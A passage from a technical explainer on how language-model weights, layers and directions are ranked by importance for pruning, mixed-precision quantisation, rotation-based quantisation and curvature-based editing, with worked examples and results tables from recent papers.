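1. Delete many random sets of layers, with equal numbers of sets at each chosen size, and score each pruned model by the original perplexity divided by the new one.
2. Train a small neural network to predict this score from the list of layers that remain.
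3. Use the small network to predict how much adding each layer would improve the score in many other random sets, and average the results.
4. Delete the layers with the lowest averages.

Any errors in the small network's predictions carry over into the estimates. The estimates also depend on which set sizes the sampling covers, since a layer that matters little in a nearly complete model may matter a lot after ten others are removed.

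The method's authors compared it with Block Influence and with SLEB, which deletes layers step by step. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2.

| Model and layers deleted | Block Influence | SLEB | Shapley estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 3 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, 9 | 82.0 | 27.5 | 24.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, 12 | 158.0 | 58.1 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, 3 | 23.9 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, 9 | 2,550 | 63.8 | 45.3 |
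| Llama-3-8B, 12 | 15,139 | 126.9 | 304.5 |

Block Influence falls far behind as the number of deleted layers grows, as expected of a score that ignores interactions between layers. It can still be better than other scores that take little compute. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) found that it was a better guide to which layers a model could skip than a measure of how much each layer adds to the model's overall depth of processing.

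SLEB achieves most of the improvement over Block Influence without Shapley values, and it does better than the Shapley estimate in two of the six rows. In the last row, where 12 layers are deleted from Llama-3-8B, which method does better depends on the test text. SLEB has lower perplexity on WikiText-2, but the Shapley estimate has lower perplexity on C4 web text, at 65.9 against 90.0 for SLEB.

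## Deciding which weights get more bits

Quantisation allows finer choices than deletion, since one matrix might get 8 bits per weight and another 3. An engineer with a fixed amount of memory wants to use more bits where rounding would do the most harm. The resulting allocation ranks the parts of a network by their sensitivity to rounding.

### Rounding to a grid

A weight stored in b bits can take at most 2^b values. The simplest schemes space these values evenly. In the symmetric grid used for the three-input neuron in the first section, the spacing is Δ = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1), so for a given b, the weight with the largest magnitude alone determines the spacing for all the others.

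If a group of weights lies between −0.1 and 0.1, a 3-bit grid has a spacing of about 0.033, and rounding moves no weight by more than 0.017. Adding one weight of 1.0 to the group increases the spacing to 0.33. Every weight except the outlier is then closer to zero than to the next grid value, so it rounds to zero.

Engineers limit this damage by dividing each matrix into small groups, often of 128 weights, and giving each group its own spacing. An outlier can then reduce the precision of at most 127 other weights. Storing a 16-bit spacing for each group adds 16/128 = 0.125 bits per weight, which is why researchers report averages such as 2.125 bits. Other methods rotate the weights and activations before rounding to spread out the outliers.

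GPTQ, a widely used method, is the rounding counterpart of SparseGPT and adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded in the same way. Up to a constant factor, the cost of rounding weight q is

(w_q − Q(w_q))² / [H⁻¹]_qq

where Q(w_q) is the rounded value. This is the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula with the rounding error in place of the whole weight. Pruning is the special case in which the grid contains only zero.

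### The allocation rule

If a weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between two grid values, its mean squared rounding error is Δ²/12. Each extra bit roughly halves Δ, which divides the squared error by four. By the second-order expansion behind the pruning scores, the loss rises in proportion to the squared error times the curvature. The expected damage from storing group i with b_i bits is then

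D_i = s_i · 2^(−2b_i)

where the sensitivity s_i combines the curvature along the group's weights with the square of their range.

Suppose the groups are of equal size and the average number of bits, b̄, is fixed. At the best allocation, moving a small fraction of a bit from one group to another cannot reduce the total damage, so a little extra precision must be worth the same everywhere. The derivative of D_i with respect to b_i is −2 ln 2 · D_i, so all the D_i must equal some constant c. Taking logarithms gives b_i = ½ log₂ s_i − ½ log₂ c. Averaging over the groups eliminates c and leaves

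b_i = b̄ + ½ log₂(s_i / G)

where G is the geometric mean of the sensitivities.

Suppose two groups of equal size have sensitivities 256 and 1, and the average is 4 bits. The geometric mean of the sensitivities is 16, so the groups get 6 and 2 bits. The total damage is then 256 · 2⁻¹² + 2⁻⁴ = 0.125, compared with 256 · 2⁻⁸ + 2⁻⁸ = 1.004 if both groups had 4 bits, an eightfold reduction for the same memory. In general, the reduction factor equals the arithmetic mean of the sensitivities divided by their geometric mean. If the sensitivities differed by a factor of only 4, the reduction factor would be 1.25.

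Bit counts are a poor measure of relative importance because they depend on the logarithm of sensitivity. A 256-fold difference in sensitivity becomes a difference of 4 bits. Raising the average from 4 bits to 8 would change the two groups' allocations from 6 and 2 bits to 10 and 6, so the ratio between them would fall from 3 to 1.67 even though the network hadn't changed.

A case study of Llama-3-8B in *ScaleBITS* (2026) fits the prediction that good allocations even out the damage. With 3 bits everywhere, the estimated damage was concentrated in the second and last layers. After the search for a better allocation, the estimated damage in those layers was much lower.

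### Where the rule fails

At an average of 2 bits, the rule would give the first group 4 bits and the second group 0, which deletes the second group. With a larger difference in sensitivity, the second group would get a negative number of bits. Real bit widths must also come from a short list, so current methods usually treat the choice as a knapsack problem. They pick one width for each part of the model to minimise the total estimated damage while fitting the model in memory. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, chooses among widths from 2 to 8 bits.

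The assumption that each extra bit halves the spacing also fails. The symmetric grid has seven steps on each side of zero at 4 bits, three at 3 bits and one at 2 bits. Going from 3 to 2 bits therefore triples the spacing, which multiplies the squared error by nine rather than four. With errors this large, the quadratic approximation becomes unreliable, and the total damage need not equal the sum of the damage from each layer.

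HosseinpourFardi, Alihadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role*, had this problem with GPT-2 small. They quantised only the query, key and value matrices, to an average of exactly 3 bits. Allocating bits by curvature gave a perplexity of 86.36, worse than the 38.35 from using 3 bits everywhere. Because the average was fixed, giving any block more than 3 bits meant reducing another to 2, and using 2 bits everywhere gave a perplexity of 5,138. They attribute the poor result to the additive objective, which cannot represent damage that increases extremely sharply in a single block. Penalising errors in early blocks more heavily reduced perplexity to 43.93.

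The same approach worked well on Mistral-7B, also at an average of 3 bits. Perplexity was 8.74 with uniform precision, 5.23 with mixed precision and 4.82 without quantisation. Some blocks of Mistral-7B must also have had fewer than 3 bits, so a single 2-bit block does not always ruin a model's performance. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues ran each experiment with only one random seed.

*MixQuant* (Misra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) guards against extreme allocations. The further a layer already is above the minimum width, the more the algorithm discounts the expected benefit of giving it another bit, so spare bits tend to go to layers still at the minimum.

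### Sensitive layers and columns

Early work on image classifiers allocated bits to whole layers. *HAWQ* (2019) ranked layers by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Its successor, *HAWQ-V2* (2019), notes that this ignores every other direction and gives only a ranking, so the bit widths must still be chosen by hand. *HAWQ-V2* instead uses the average of all the eigenvalues and chooses the widths automatically.

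Average curvature is a better guide to rounding damage than the largest curvature because rounding errors have no preferred direction. Suppose one layer has curvatures of 10, 0, 0 and 0 in four directions, and another has a curvature of 6 in all four. The largest curvature ranks the first layer higher, but errors of equal size would on average do more than twice as much damage in the second. According to the survey *Mixed-Precision Neural Networks* (2022), HAWQ-V2 also fine-tunes the network after quantising it, so the final accuracy reflects both the bit allocation and the fine-tuning.

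In language models, a few matrices can cause most of the damage from quantisation. Ichikawa and colleagues report that quantising every matrix in Llama-3-8B to 4 bits, without small groups, was catastrophic for this reason. An allocation that took activations into account avoided the failure. For instance, it gave extra bits to the down matrix in layer 1, which has large activation outliers. This may be the same weak point that *ScaleBITS* located in the model's second layer.

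Outliers cause more trouble when a method quantises the activations too, since one large activation widens the grid for the others. According to *SERQ* (Park, Kim and Choi, 2026), the 2022 method LLM.int8() handles this by sending the outlier features and the weights that multiply them through a separate 16-bit calculation and doing the rest in 8 bits. The separation has to happen while the model runs, which slows it down.

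In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) asked which weights need protection when a method rounds only the weights. They quantised OPT models to 3 bits but kept 1% of the input channels at 16 bits. An input channel is all the weights in a matrix that multiply the same input. The table shows perplexity on WikiText.

| Channels kept at 16 bits | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119.00 | 23.54 | 46.04 |
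| 1%, at random | 109.38 | 24.23 | 42.00 |
| 1% with the largest weights | 98.55 | 22.37 | 48.96 |
| 1% with the largest inputs | 16.91 | 11.39 | 10.43 |
| All | 14.62 | 10.86 | 10.13 |

Choosing channels by weight size was little better than choosing at random, and in the largest model it was worse. The difference between rounding and deletion explains why. Deletion changes a weight by its full size, so Wanda estimates the effect by multiplying the size of the weight by the size of its input. Rounding changes every weight in a group by at most half the spacing between rounding levels, whatever the weight's size, so the estimate depends only on the size of the input.

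Mixing 3-bit and 16-bit numbers in one matrix is slow on ordinary hardware, so AWQ instead multiplies a sensitive channel's weights by a factor s before rounding and divides the channel's input by s. The two scalings cancel, but the channel's rounding error shrinks by about a factor of s, as long as the larger weights don't widen the spacing between rounding levels. Doubling a channel's weights therefore reduces its error about as much as one extra bit would.

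In OPT-6.7B, doubling the weights in the 1% of channels with the largest inputs lowered perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92. Multiplying them by four gave 12.36, because it widened the grid in about a fifth of the groups and so made the rounding of the other weights there coarser. Lin and colleagues then searched for a factor for every channel and reached 11.39, the same perplexity as keeping 1% of channels at 16 bits. Every weight still has 3 bits, so a method can give all weights the same number of bits and still protect some more than others.

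Park and colleagues also keep the main matrix at one precision. They add a small second matrix, also in 4 bits, that corrects the rounding errors in the most sensitive channels.

### Sensitive single weights

Other methods protect individual weights. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, describe two 2023 methods that keep under 1% of weights at 16 bits. SpQR chooses them with GPTQ's estimate of the damage to a layer's output. SqueezeLLM chooses 0.4% by size and another 0.05% by Fisher information. Storing the largest weights separately can help even if they are not sensitive, because it narrows the range the grid must cover. Each weight stored this way takes 32 bits, because the computer must also store its position. Keeping 1% of weights this way in a 2-bit model adds an average of 0.3 bits per weight.

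Cui and Wang (2024), in *Cherry on Top*, use the term "parameter heterogeneity" for large differences in how strongly rounding individual weights affects the model. They define a weight's impact as its diagonal entry in the Hessian, which they estimate by the average squared gradient. For each matrix, they compute

heterogeneity score = mean impact of the top 1% / largest impact in the bottom 99%

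In a sample of 4,096 weights from one Llama-2-7B matrix, 99% had an impact below 0.1, while a few "cherry" weights had impacts between 5 and 30. Mistral, Gemma and Vicuna models showed a similar pattern. The heterogeneity score was higher for impact than for weight size or activation size. Cui and Wang argue that this makes impact the best way to choose weights.

That argument is weak because impact is a squared quantity. Squaring a measure increases any heterogeneity score that is already above 1, without changing how the weights rank. In the Llama-2-7B sample, the cherry weights' impacts were 50 to 300 times the largest impact among the rest. Taking square roots would reduce those ratios to about 7 to 17.

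Better evidence comes from directly comparing ways to choose which weights to protect. Their method, CherryQ, keeps 1 in 256 columns of each matrix at 16 bits and trains the model with the other weights rounded. In Llama-2-7B at 3 bits, perplexity on WikiText-2 was 6.90 with no protected columns and 5.47 without quantisation. Protecting columns chosen by weight size lowered it to 6.58, by activation size to 6.03 and by impact to 5.93. Choosing by impact closed about two thirds of the gap, while choosing by weight size closed less than a quarter. The advantage of impact over activation size was small, at 0.10, and only 0.01 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Because CherryQ protects whole columns, these results don't test the claim that single weights matter, which rests on the gradient estimates.

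The choice of cherry weights depended only partly on the text used. Selections based on different general text datasets shared 60–86% of their weights, depending on the model, whereas two random selections would share less than 1%.

Such estimates can also improve a training objective. *Enhancing Ultra-Low-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models Through Saliency-Aware Partial Retraining* (Cao and Aref, 2025) added a penalty on the squared distance between each weight and its rounded value. Penalising all weights equally did not improve on the baseline, but multiplying each term by SqueezeLLM's squared-gradient score gave a modest gain. It reduced the accuracy lost to quantisation by 10.85% in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and by 7.54% in a 13-billion-parameter one.

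### Task-Circuit Quantization

Xiao and colleagues developed a method, TaCQ, that chooses weights for a particular task. It scores each weight by

|w| · |∂L/∂w| · |Q(w) − w|

where L is the loss on examples of the task. The last two factors together estimate how much rounding the weight would change the loss. The first two together do the same for deletion. Xiao and colleagues include |w| because the rounding estimate is almost zero for a weight that lies close to a grid value, even if the loss depends strongly on it. They can also predict the rounded value only approximately, since protecting some weights changes how the others round.

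The method has four steps:

1. Quantise the whole model with GPTQ and record where each weight lands.
2. Compute the score on each calibration example and average the results.
3. Keep the highest-scoring weights, about 0.35% of the total, at 16 bits.
4. Quantise the rest with GPTQ, using the same calibration data.

The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at about 2 bits, with every method calibrated on the task being tested. Spider tests how well a model writes database queries. SliM-LLM gives some groups of columns one bit more and others one bit fewer.

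| Method | Average bits | GSM8K | MMLU | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantised | 16 | 73.5 | 66.5 | 67.6 |
| GPTQ | 2.00 | 2.9 | 26.8 | 0.2 |
| SpQR | 2.14 | 1.2 | 25.9 | 0.0 |
| SqueezeLLM | 2.15 | 2.1 | 26.3 | 0.0 |
| SliM-LLM | 2.125 | 20.1 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| TaCQ | 2.10–2.12 | 36.1 | 49.2 | 21.9 |

TaCQ has a large lead, though the model still loses half its accuracy on GSM8K. The comparison puts SpQR at a disadvantage, because it had to store most weights in a single bit to stay within the budget. At about 3 bits the lead nearly disappears. TaCQ scored 67.1 on GSM8K and SliM-LLM 66.2, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

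Xiao and colleagues also changed only the score and kept the rest of the procedure the same. These are the results on MMLU.

| Score used to choose weights | 2 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 33.0 | 59.8 |
| Gradient size | 42.7 | 62.1 |
| Weight × gradient (deletion estimate) | 47.9 | 63.3 |
| Gradient × rounding error (rounding estimate) | 47.8 | 63.2 |
| All three factors | 49.2 | 63.9 |

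The deletion and rounding estimates work equally well. Xiao and colleagues note that most weights lie near zero and that zero is always on the quantisation grid. Rounding a weight to zero is the same as deleting it, so the two estimates are identical for that weight.

TaCQ's gains from task data suggest that different tasks may depend on different weights. The next table shows accuracy on MMLU's humanities questions after calibration on three kinds of text. The unquantised model scores 63.4, and guessing would score about 25.

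| Calibration data | GPTQ, 2 bits | TaCQ, 2 bits | GPTQ, 3 bits | TaCQ, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 24.7 | 31.2 | 41.7 | 56.5 |
| MMLU science and technology | 25.1 | 37.6 | 44.9 | 59.9 |
| MMLU humanities | 26.1 | 48.0 | 51.2 | 60.2 |

At 3 bits, calibrating on humanities questions instead of WikiText-2 improved GPTQ by 9.5 points and TaCQ by less than 4. GPTQ protects no weights, so its gain must come from how it adjusts the weights during rounding. TaCQ makes the same adjustments with the same data, so its gain may have the same source. At 2 bits, GPTQ scores close to chance with any calibration data, so its scores don't show how much of TaCQ's 17-point gain comes from the choice of weights. Choosing the weights with one dataset and adjusting the rest with another would separate the two effects.

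The format of the questions may also matter more than the subject. At 3 bits, calibrating TaCQ on science questions gives nearly all the benefit of calibrating on humanities questions. The 10-point difference between the two calibrations at 2 bits is the best evidence that some weights matter more for particular subjects, although the adjustments could explain that too.

The choice of calibration data matters less as the number of bits grows. With GPTQ at 3 bits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 17.5 on GSM8K after calibration on web text and 52.0 after calibration on GSM8K. At 4 bits the scores were 62.6 and 65.0, and at 8 bits they were 72.5 and 72.6.

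### Allocating bits across the whole model

Models of the same size in memory can differ greatly in quality. Misra and colleagues compared six ways of allocating bits that each reduced Llama-3.2-3B to about 1.25 gigabytes. Perplexity ranged from 12.4 to 17.1 and average accuracy from 40.4% to 48.5%.

Finding a good allocation is difficult because a layer's sensitivity depends on the other layers. Most methods score a layer while keeping all the others at full precision, although the final model quantises other layers too. Misra and colleagues measured the distortion of several matrices under 20 random combinations of bit widths in the earlier layers. The relative spread between the largest and smallest values reached two to three orders of magnitude. They therefore average each matrix's score over random combinations and use the same table of averages for any memory budget.

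*GAMMA* (2026) claims to learn a stable ranking of sensitivities that serves every budget. This is compatible with the previous finding, because scores can change greatly in size while their order stays roughly the same. *GAMMA* also avoids scoring parts in isolation, and reports that an average of 2.5 bits can match the quality of a uniform 3 bits.

Interactions between layers may matter less when more bits are available. *Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* (2026) compares two versions of its method, apparently with and without a step that accounts for other layers. On Llama-2-7B, both gave a perplexity of 5.28 at 3.25 bits and 5.05 at 3.75 bits.

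Curvature can also be a worse guide than the type of matrix. In a second experiment, HosseinpourFardi and colleagues quantised only the MLPs of GPT-2. At an average of 3 bits, perplexity was 53.71 with uniform precision, 120.70 when they allocated bits by curvature, and 46.15 when they allocated bits by quantising one matrix at a time and measuring the change in the model's output. Whenever the average fell between whole numbers of bits, the allocation based on these measurements gave more bits to the first matrix of every MLP than to the second.

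On Mistral-7B they then tried a rule that gave each of the seven matrix types a fixed offset, without estimating sensitivity. At 4.5 bits it reached a perplexity of 6.93, against 7.16 for their curvature method and 6.64 for the unquantised model. Such a rule may not transfer between models. GPT-2's second MLP matrix got fewer bits, but Ichikawa and colleagues' method gave extra bits to one of the corresponding "down" matrices in Llama-3-8B.

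The same study also gives a reason not to judge an allocation by local error. In one run, further training made a block's output 4.6 times more accurate by the study's measure, but the whole model's perplexity rose 32-fold.

*WINDQuant* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) replaced the sensitivity formula with reinforcement learning. It divides Llama-3.1-8B into about 3,600 chunks of columns and learns by trial and error how many bits to give each one. At an average of 1.96 bits, the model's accuracy over five tests was 70.2%, compared with 74.6% for the original, and its perplexity rose from 5.56 to 7.90. It is unclear how much of this success comes from the learned allocation, because the system also stores 3% of weights in 8 bits, sets minimum precisions for some layers, and gives a chunk more bits when its error is too large. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards contribute.

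### Rounding and removal measure different things

A weight can be vital to a network and still have no rounding error. In the symmetric scheme, the grid spacing is the magnitude of the largest weight in each group divided by a whole number, so simple rounding leaves that weight unchanged at any width from 2 bits up. This is true even of a super weight, whose deletion would destroy the model. However, a large weight also widens the grid spacing, so the other weights in its group are rounded more coarsely.

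For other weights, the rounding error depends partly on how close the weight happens to be to a grid value. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 3 and another is 2. With 3 bits the spacing is 1, so the weight of 2 is exact. With 4 bits the spacing is 3/7, the nearest grid value is 2.14, and the error is 0.14. The extra bit makes this weight less accurate, although it reduces the error of the group as a whole. Rounding scores are therefore more informative about layers or columns, where these chance differences average out, than about single weights.

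Cui and Wang's impact differs from the other two measures because it measures damage per unit of movement, regardless of how far the weight will move. The table compares all three measures for weights on a grid with a spacing of 1, using the second-order estimate of the loss.

| Weight | Impact (H) | Damage from rounding, ½H(Q(w) − w)² | Damage from deletion, ½Hw² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2 | 0 | 9.00 |
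| 1.1 | 10 | 0.05 | 6.05 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Each measure ranks a different weight first. But if zero is on the grid, the estimated damage from rounding a weight never exceeds the estimated damage from deleting it, because rounding to the nearest grid value never moves the weight further than setting it to zero would. So a weight that is safe to delete by this estimate is also safe to round, though not necessarily the reverse. GPTQ can break this guarantee because its adjustments may move a weight further than simple rounding would.

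The two measures differ more as the number of bits grows. At 2 bits, many weights round to zero, so rounding them is the same as deleting them. At 8 bits, rounding changes almost no weight enough to matter, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct stays within about one point of its original GSM8K score. Its weights then all look equally unimportant by their rounding scores, although deleting any one of them would do as much damage as before.

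## Checking whether importance belongs to weights or to directions

Many different sets of weights can give a network exactly the same outputs. If switching from one set to another changes which weights look vital, then a ranking of individual weights partly reflects which set was chosen. Engineers switch between sets to make models easier to quantise. Researchers who want to understand models have instead looked for parts that stay the same whichever set is used.

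### Rewriting a network without changing its function

Suppose a neuron reads two entries of the residual stream with weights 8 and 0, so that y = 8x₁. Now describe the same two entries along different axes:

x₁′ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and x₂′ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

The neuron needs a weight of 8/√2 ≈ 5.66 on each new entry to produce the same output. One essential weight and one with no effect have become two equal weights. This literature calls such a change of axes, which preserves all lengths and angles, a rotation.

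The table assumes that x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and that each has a mean square of 1.

| Version | Weights | Mean squared change in y, first weight zeroed | Second weight zeroed | Both zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 and 0 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Rotated | 5.66 and 5.66 | 32 | 32 | 64 |

In the original version, one of the two weights can be deleted without changing the output. In the rotated version, deleting either weight loses half of the output's mean square. Whether half the weights are dispensable therefore depends on which description of the neuron is used. Only deleting both weights has the same effect in the two versions.

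The same rewriting works for a whole transformer. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) multiplies every matrix that writes to the residual stream by a rotation matrix Q, and every matrix that reads from the stream by Q's inverse. The model rescales each token's vector between writing and reading, but this doesn't interfere because rotation doesn't change the vector's length. The learned scaling factors must first be moved into the neighbouring matrices.

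In the MLP described in the first section, multiplying all the up-matrix weights into a neuron by 10 and dividing all its down-matrix weights by 10 also leaves the output unchanged. An up weight of 2 and a down weight of 3 become 20 and 0.3, so magnitude pruning would now delete the down weight before the up weight. The Optimal Brain Damage score stays the same because when a weight grows tenfold, its curvature falls to a hundredth, and (10w)² · H/100 = w²H. The product of weight and gradient is also unchanged.

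Wanda's scores for the up weights rise tenfold, but its choices stay the same because it compares only weights that lead into the same neuron. Cui and Wang's "impact" is less robust to this rescaling because it uses the curvature alone. It would fall to a hundredth for this neuron's up weights and rise a hundredfold for its down weights. The choice of "cherries" therefore depends partly on an arbitrary scale.

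Non-linear functions limit these freedoms. Suppose two neurons have the values 1 and −1, and the next step replaces negative values with zero, giving 1 and 0. Along the rotated axes the values are 0 and 1.41, so the step changes nothing, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. When a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, the neurons can therefore be reordered and to some extent rescaled, but not rotated. No such function acts on the separate entries of the residual stream. A claim that a particular MLP neuron matters is therefore easier to justify than a claim about a particular entry of the stream, or about a single weight leading to it.

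### Using rotation to avoid mixed precision

Mixed precision limits the rounding damage from outliers by protecting the sensitive parts. Rotation can spread the outliers out instead. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the usual measure of how far its weights are from being spread evenly is

μ = max|W_ij| · √(mn) / ‖W‖

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. This is the largest weight divided by the root mean square weight. It is 1.41 for the weights (8, 0) and 1, the minimum, for (5.66, 5.66). Researchers call a matrix with a low μ "incoherent".

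*QuIP#* (Tseng, Chee and colleagues, 2024) rotates each matrix on both sides with a randomised Hadamard transform. This flips the signs of randomly chosen entries and then multiplies by a matrix whose entries all have the same absolute value, so every new weight is a mixture of all the old ones. The paper proves an upper bound on μ after rotation that holds with high probability whatever the original matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, μ is at most about 45 with 99% probability. If only one weight were nonzero, μ would be 4,096 before rotation.

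The rotation also applies to the matrix of input correlations that serves as the layer's Hessian, spreading its main directions over many inputs so that no single input is especially sensitive. The rotation changes only the kind of error that rounding makes, not the damage done by any given change to the layer's function.

QuIP# rotates the inputs and outputs of each matrix while the model runs. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid much of that work by building the rotation of the residual stream into the weights beforehand. They stored all of Llama-2-70B's weights and activations in 4 bits, with no channels kept at higher precision. Perplexity rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99% of its accuracy on standard tests. With 6 or 8 bits, simple rounding caused no losses, even without calibration data.

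Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, measured the kurtosis of Llama-2-7B's activations before and after rotation. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest and equals 3 for a bell curve. It exceeded 200 in many layers before rotation and was about 3 in every layer afterwards.

They also tried 100 random rotations of the same model, with weights and activations at 4 bits. Average accuracy differed by 13 points between the best and worst rotations, although all 100 versions compute the same function before rounding. Random Hadamard rotations still differed by up to 6 points. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the rotation to minimise the quantised model's loss, without changing the underlying weights. With 4-bit weights, activations and attention cache, Llama-2-7B then averaged 64.0% on eight reasoning tests, compared with 66.9% unquantised.

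Changing the coordinate system can shift a model's accuracy after rounding by 13 points, even though the unrounded model still computes the same function. This is the clearest practical evidence that a weight's rounding score applies only within one coordinate system.

*OptRot* (Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman, 2025) finds a rotation without any data by minimising the sum of the fourth powers of the weights, which penalises outliers. The table shows perplexity on WikiText after GPTQ quantises the weights to 4 bits.

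| Model | Unquantised | No rotation | QuaRot | OptRot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.76 | 13.86 | 10.79 | 10.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 | 11.78 | 8.36 | 8.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.24 | 7.47 | 6.72 | 6.64 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.62 | 39.25 | 17.75 | 17.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.56 | 14.43 | 14.43 | 14.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.81 | 11.62 | 10.12 | 9.93 |

In five of the six models, QuaRot's fixed rotation removed 61% to 95% of the perplexity increase, and the learned rotation removed slightly more. In Qwen3-4B, rotation didn't change perplexity, but it brought the quantised model's predicted probabilities closer to the original's.

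Rotation evens out differences within matrices, but it doesn't make layers equally sensitive. Gadhikar and colleagues also tested a version of their method that uses data. It often gave slightly better results, even though its data-dependent terms barely differed from one rotation to another. They suggest that these terms act as importance scores for whole layers. Rotation therefore weakens the case for giving individual weights or channels more bits, but not the case for giving some layers more.

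### Where rotation brings little or does harm

Rotating a matrix tends to make its weights follow a bell curve, so rotation helps little if they already do. Li, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *ICQuant*, found this when they rounded weights to 3 bits and left activations alone. In Llama-2-7B, the largest 5% of weights took up about half the range that the grid had to cover. Rotation would change this little, because nearly the same is true of a bell curve. About 5% of its values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, and the largest of 4,096 values typically lies between three and a half and four away. Keeping a separate grid for the outliers worked much better than rotation.

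Gadhikar and colleagues obtained large gains from rotating weights, so the two studies seem to disagree. The studies used different models, bit widths and rounding methods, any of which could explain the disagreement.

Rotation can also undo the benefit of small groups. MXFP4, a 4-bit format that recent processors support directly, gives each block of 32 values its own scale, which must be a power of two. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) reports that simple rounding to this format raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 5.47 to 7.08, and adding a random rotation raised it to 13.09.

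Rotation preserves the total squared size of the activations, so shrinking the outliers makes other activations larger. In a sample from Llama-3-8B, rotation nearly eliminated the 1% of activations above 3 but raised the share above 1.5 from about 5% to 11%. Blocks that had held only small values now held larger ones. Rotation was mildly helpful again on Llama-2-7B when combined with GPTQ (6.29, against 6.56 for GPTQ alone), and rotating within blocks avoids most of the problem.

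The best coordinates for a model's weights can differ from the best coordinates for its activations. Gadhikar and colleagues chose a rotation to suit the weights. When they stored both weights and activations in 4 bits, it did worse than SpinQuant's rotation and often worse than QuaRot's.

### A super weight after rotation

Rotating the residual stream would replace the entry that a super weight writes to with a mixture of all the others. The algebra shows where the weight's importance would go.

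Llama-7B's stream has 4,096 entries, so a Hadamard rotation turns a super weight of size w into 4,096 weights of size w/64 (√4,096 = 64). These all lead out of the same neuron, and their squares still add up to w². Zeroing one of them would shorten the neuron's contribution by about 0.01% and introduce an error 1/64 as long as that contribution. This should do little harm, given that Qin and colleagues shrank a set of critical neurons by a fifth without any visible effect. Zeroing all 4,096 would remove the same contribution as zeroing the original super weight.

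The importance therefore spreads across the weights leading out of one neuron, which remains indispensable. This is a prediction from the algebra, not an experimental result, but it is easy to test by rotating Llama-7B and zeroing the weights.

QuaRot also rotates the vector of MLP neurons just before the down matrix. The super weight then becomes a pattern spread across all 45 million weights of that matrix, with a contribution of about w/6,700 in size to each. No single weight or channel in the rotated matrix would reveal it. Deleting the whole pattern would still cause the same damage as deleting the original super weight, because the pattern is the same direction in weight space as before.

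Yu and colleagues' search would also fail after the stream is rotated. The neuron's activation would still spike, but the output would be spread over all the entries, so it would have no spike to identify a weight. A trained model could be in this state without anyone having rotated it, which might explain some of the one-sided spikes that Wesel found.

### Ordering directions by curvature

If the axes are arbitrary, importance can instead be measured along the eigenvectors of the loss's Hessian. Rotating the axes changes the Hessian's diagonal entries, which single-weight scores use, but not its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along those eigenvectors.

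Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, estimated these directions for the MLP matrices of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). For one token, the gradient of the loss for a matrix W is the product of two vectors, the matrix's input a and the gradient g at its output. K-FAC approximates the matrix's block of the Fisher information as

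F_W ≈ G ⊗ A, with A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The approximation treats a and g as statistically independent, the same assumption that links Wanda's score to the diagonal Fisher. The saving is large. For a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008, the full Fisher block has about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries, while A and G together have about 138 million.

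Each pair of an eigenvector uᵢ of G and an eigenvector vⱼ of A defines one component of the weight matrix, uᵢvⱼᵀ, which is itself a matrix of the same size. Its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ, the product of the two eigenvalues (μⱼ here has nothing to do with incoherence). The editing procedure is as follows:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model to estimate A and G. The gradients use outputs sampled from the model's own predictions.
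2. Rewrite the weight matrix in the new coordinates, so that the amount of each component is Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
3. Rank the components by λᵢμⱼ and keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature.
4. Set the other Cᵢⱼ to zero and convert the matrix back.

If G has eigenvalues of 9 and 1, and A has eigenvalues of 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first has 72% of the total, so a threshold of 60% would keep only that component.

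Unlike the Optimal Brain Damage score, this ranking ignores the size of Cᵢⱼ, so the edit deletes a low-curvature component even if the matrix contains a lot of it. Because it uses curvature alone, the ranking is also subject to the scaling problem. Rescaling an up matrix against a down matrix would change the eigenvectors and their order, whereas rotating the stream rotates the components with it, so the edited model computes the same function.

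Merullo and colleagues edited the up and gate matrices in three of the model's 32 layers (23, 24 and 25), keeping 60% of the curvature. They gave the model 64 tokens from each of a set of training passages it had memorised and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. They also tested it on famous historical quotations. They compared this edit with two other methods. BalancedSubnet uses examples of text the model should forget to learn which individual weights to switch off. The other method needs no data and deletes a matrix's smallest components, as ranked by singular value decomposition (SVD).

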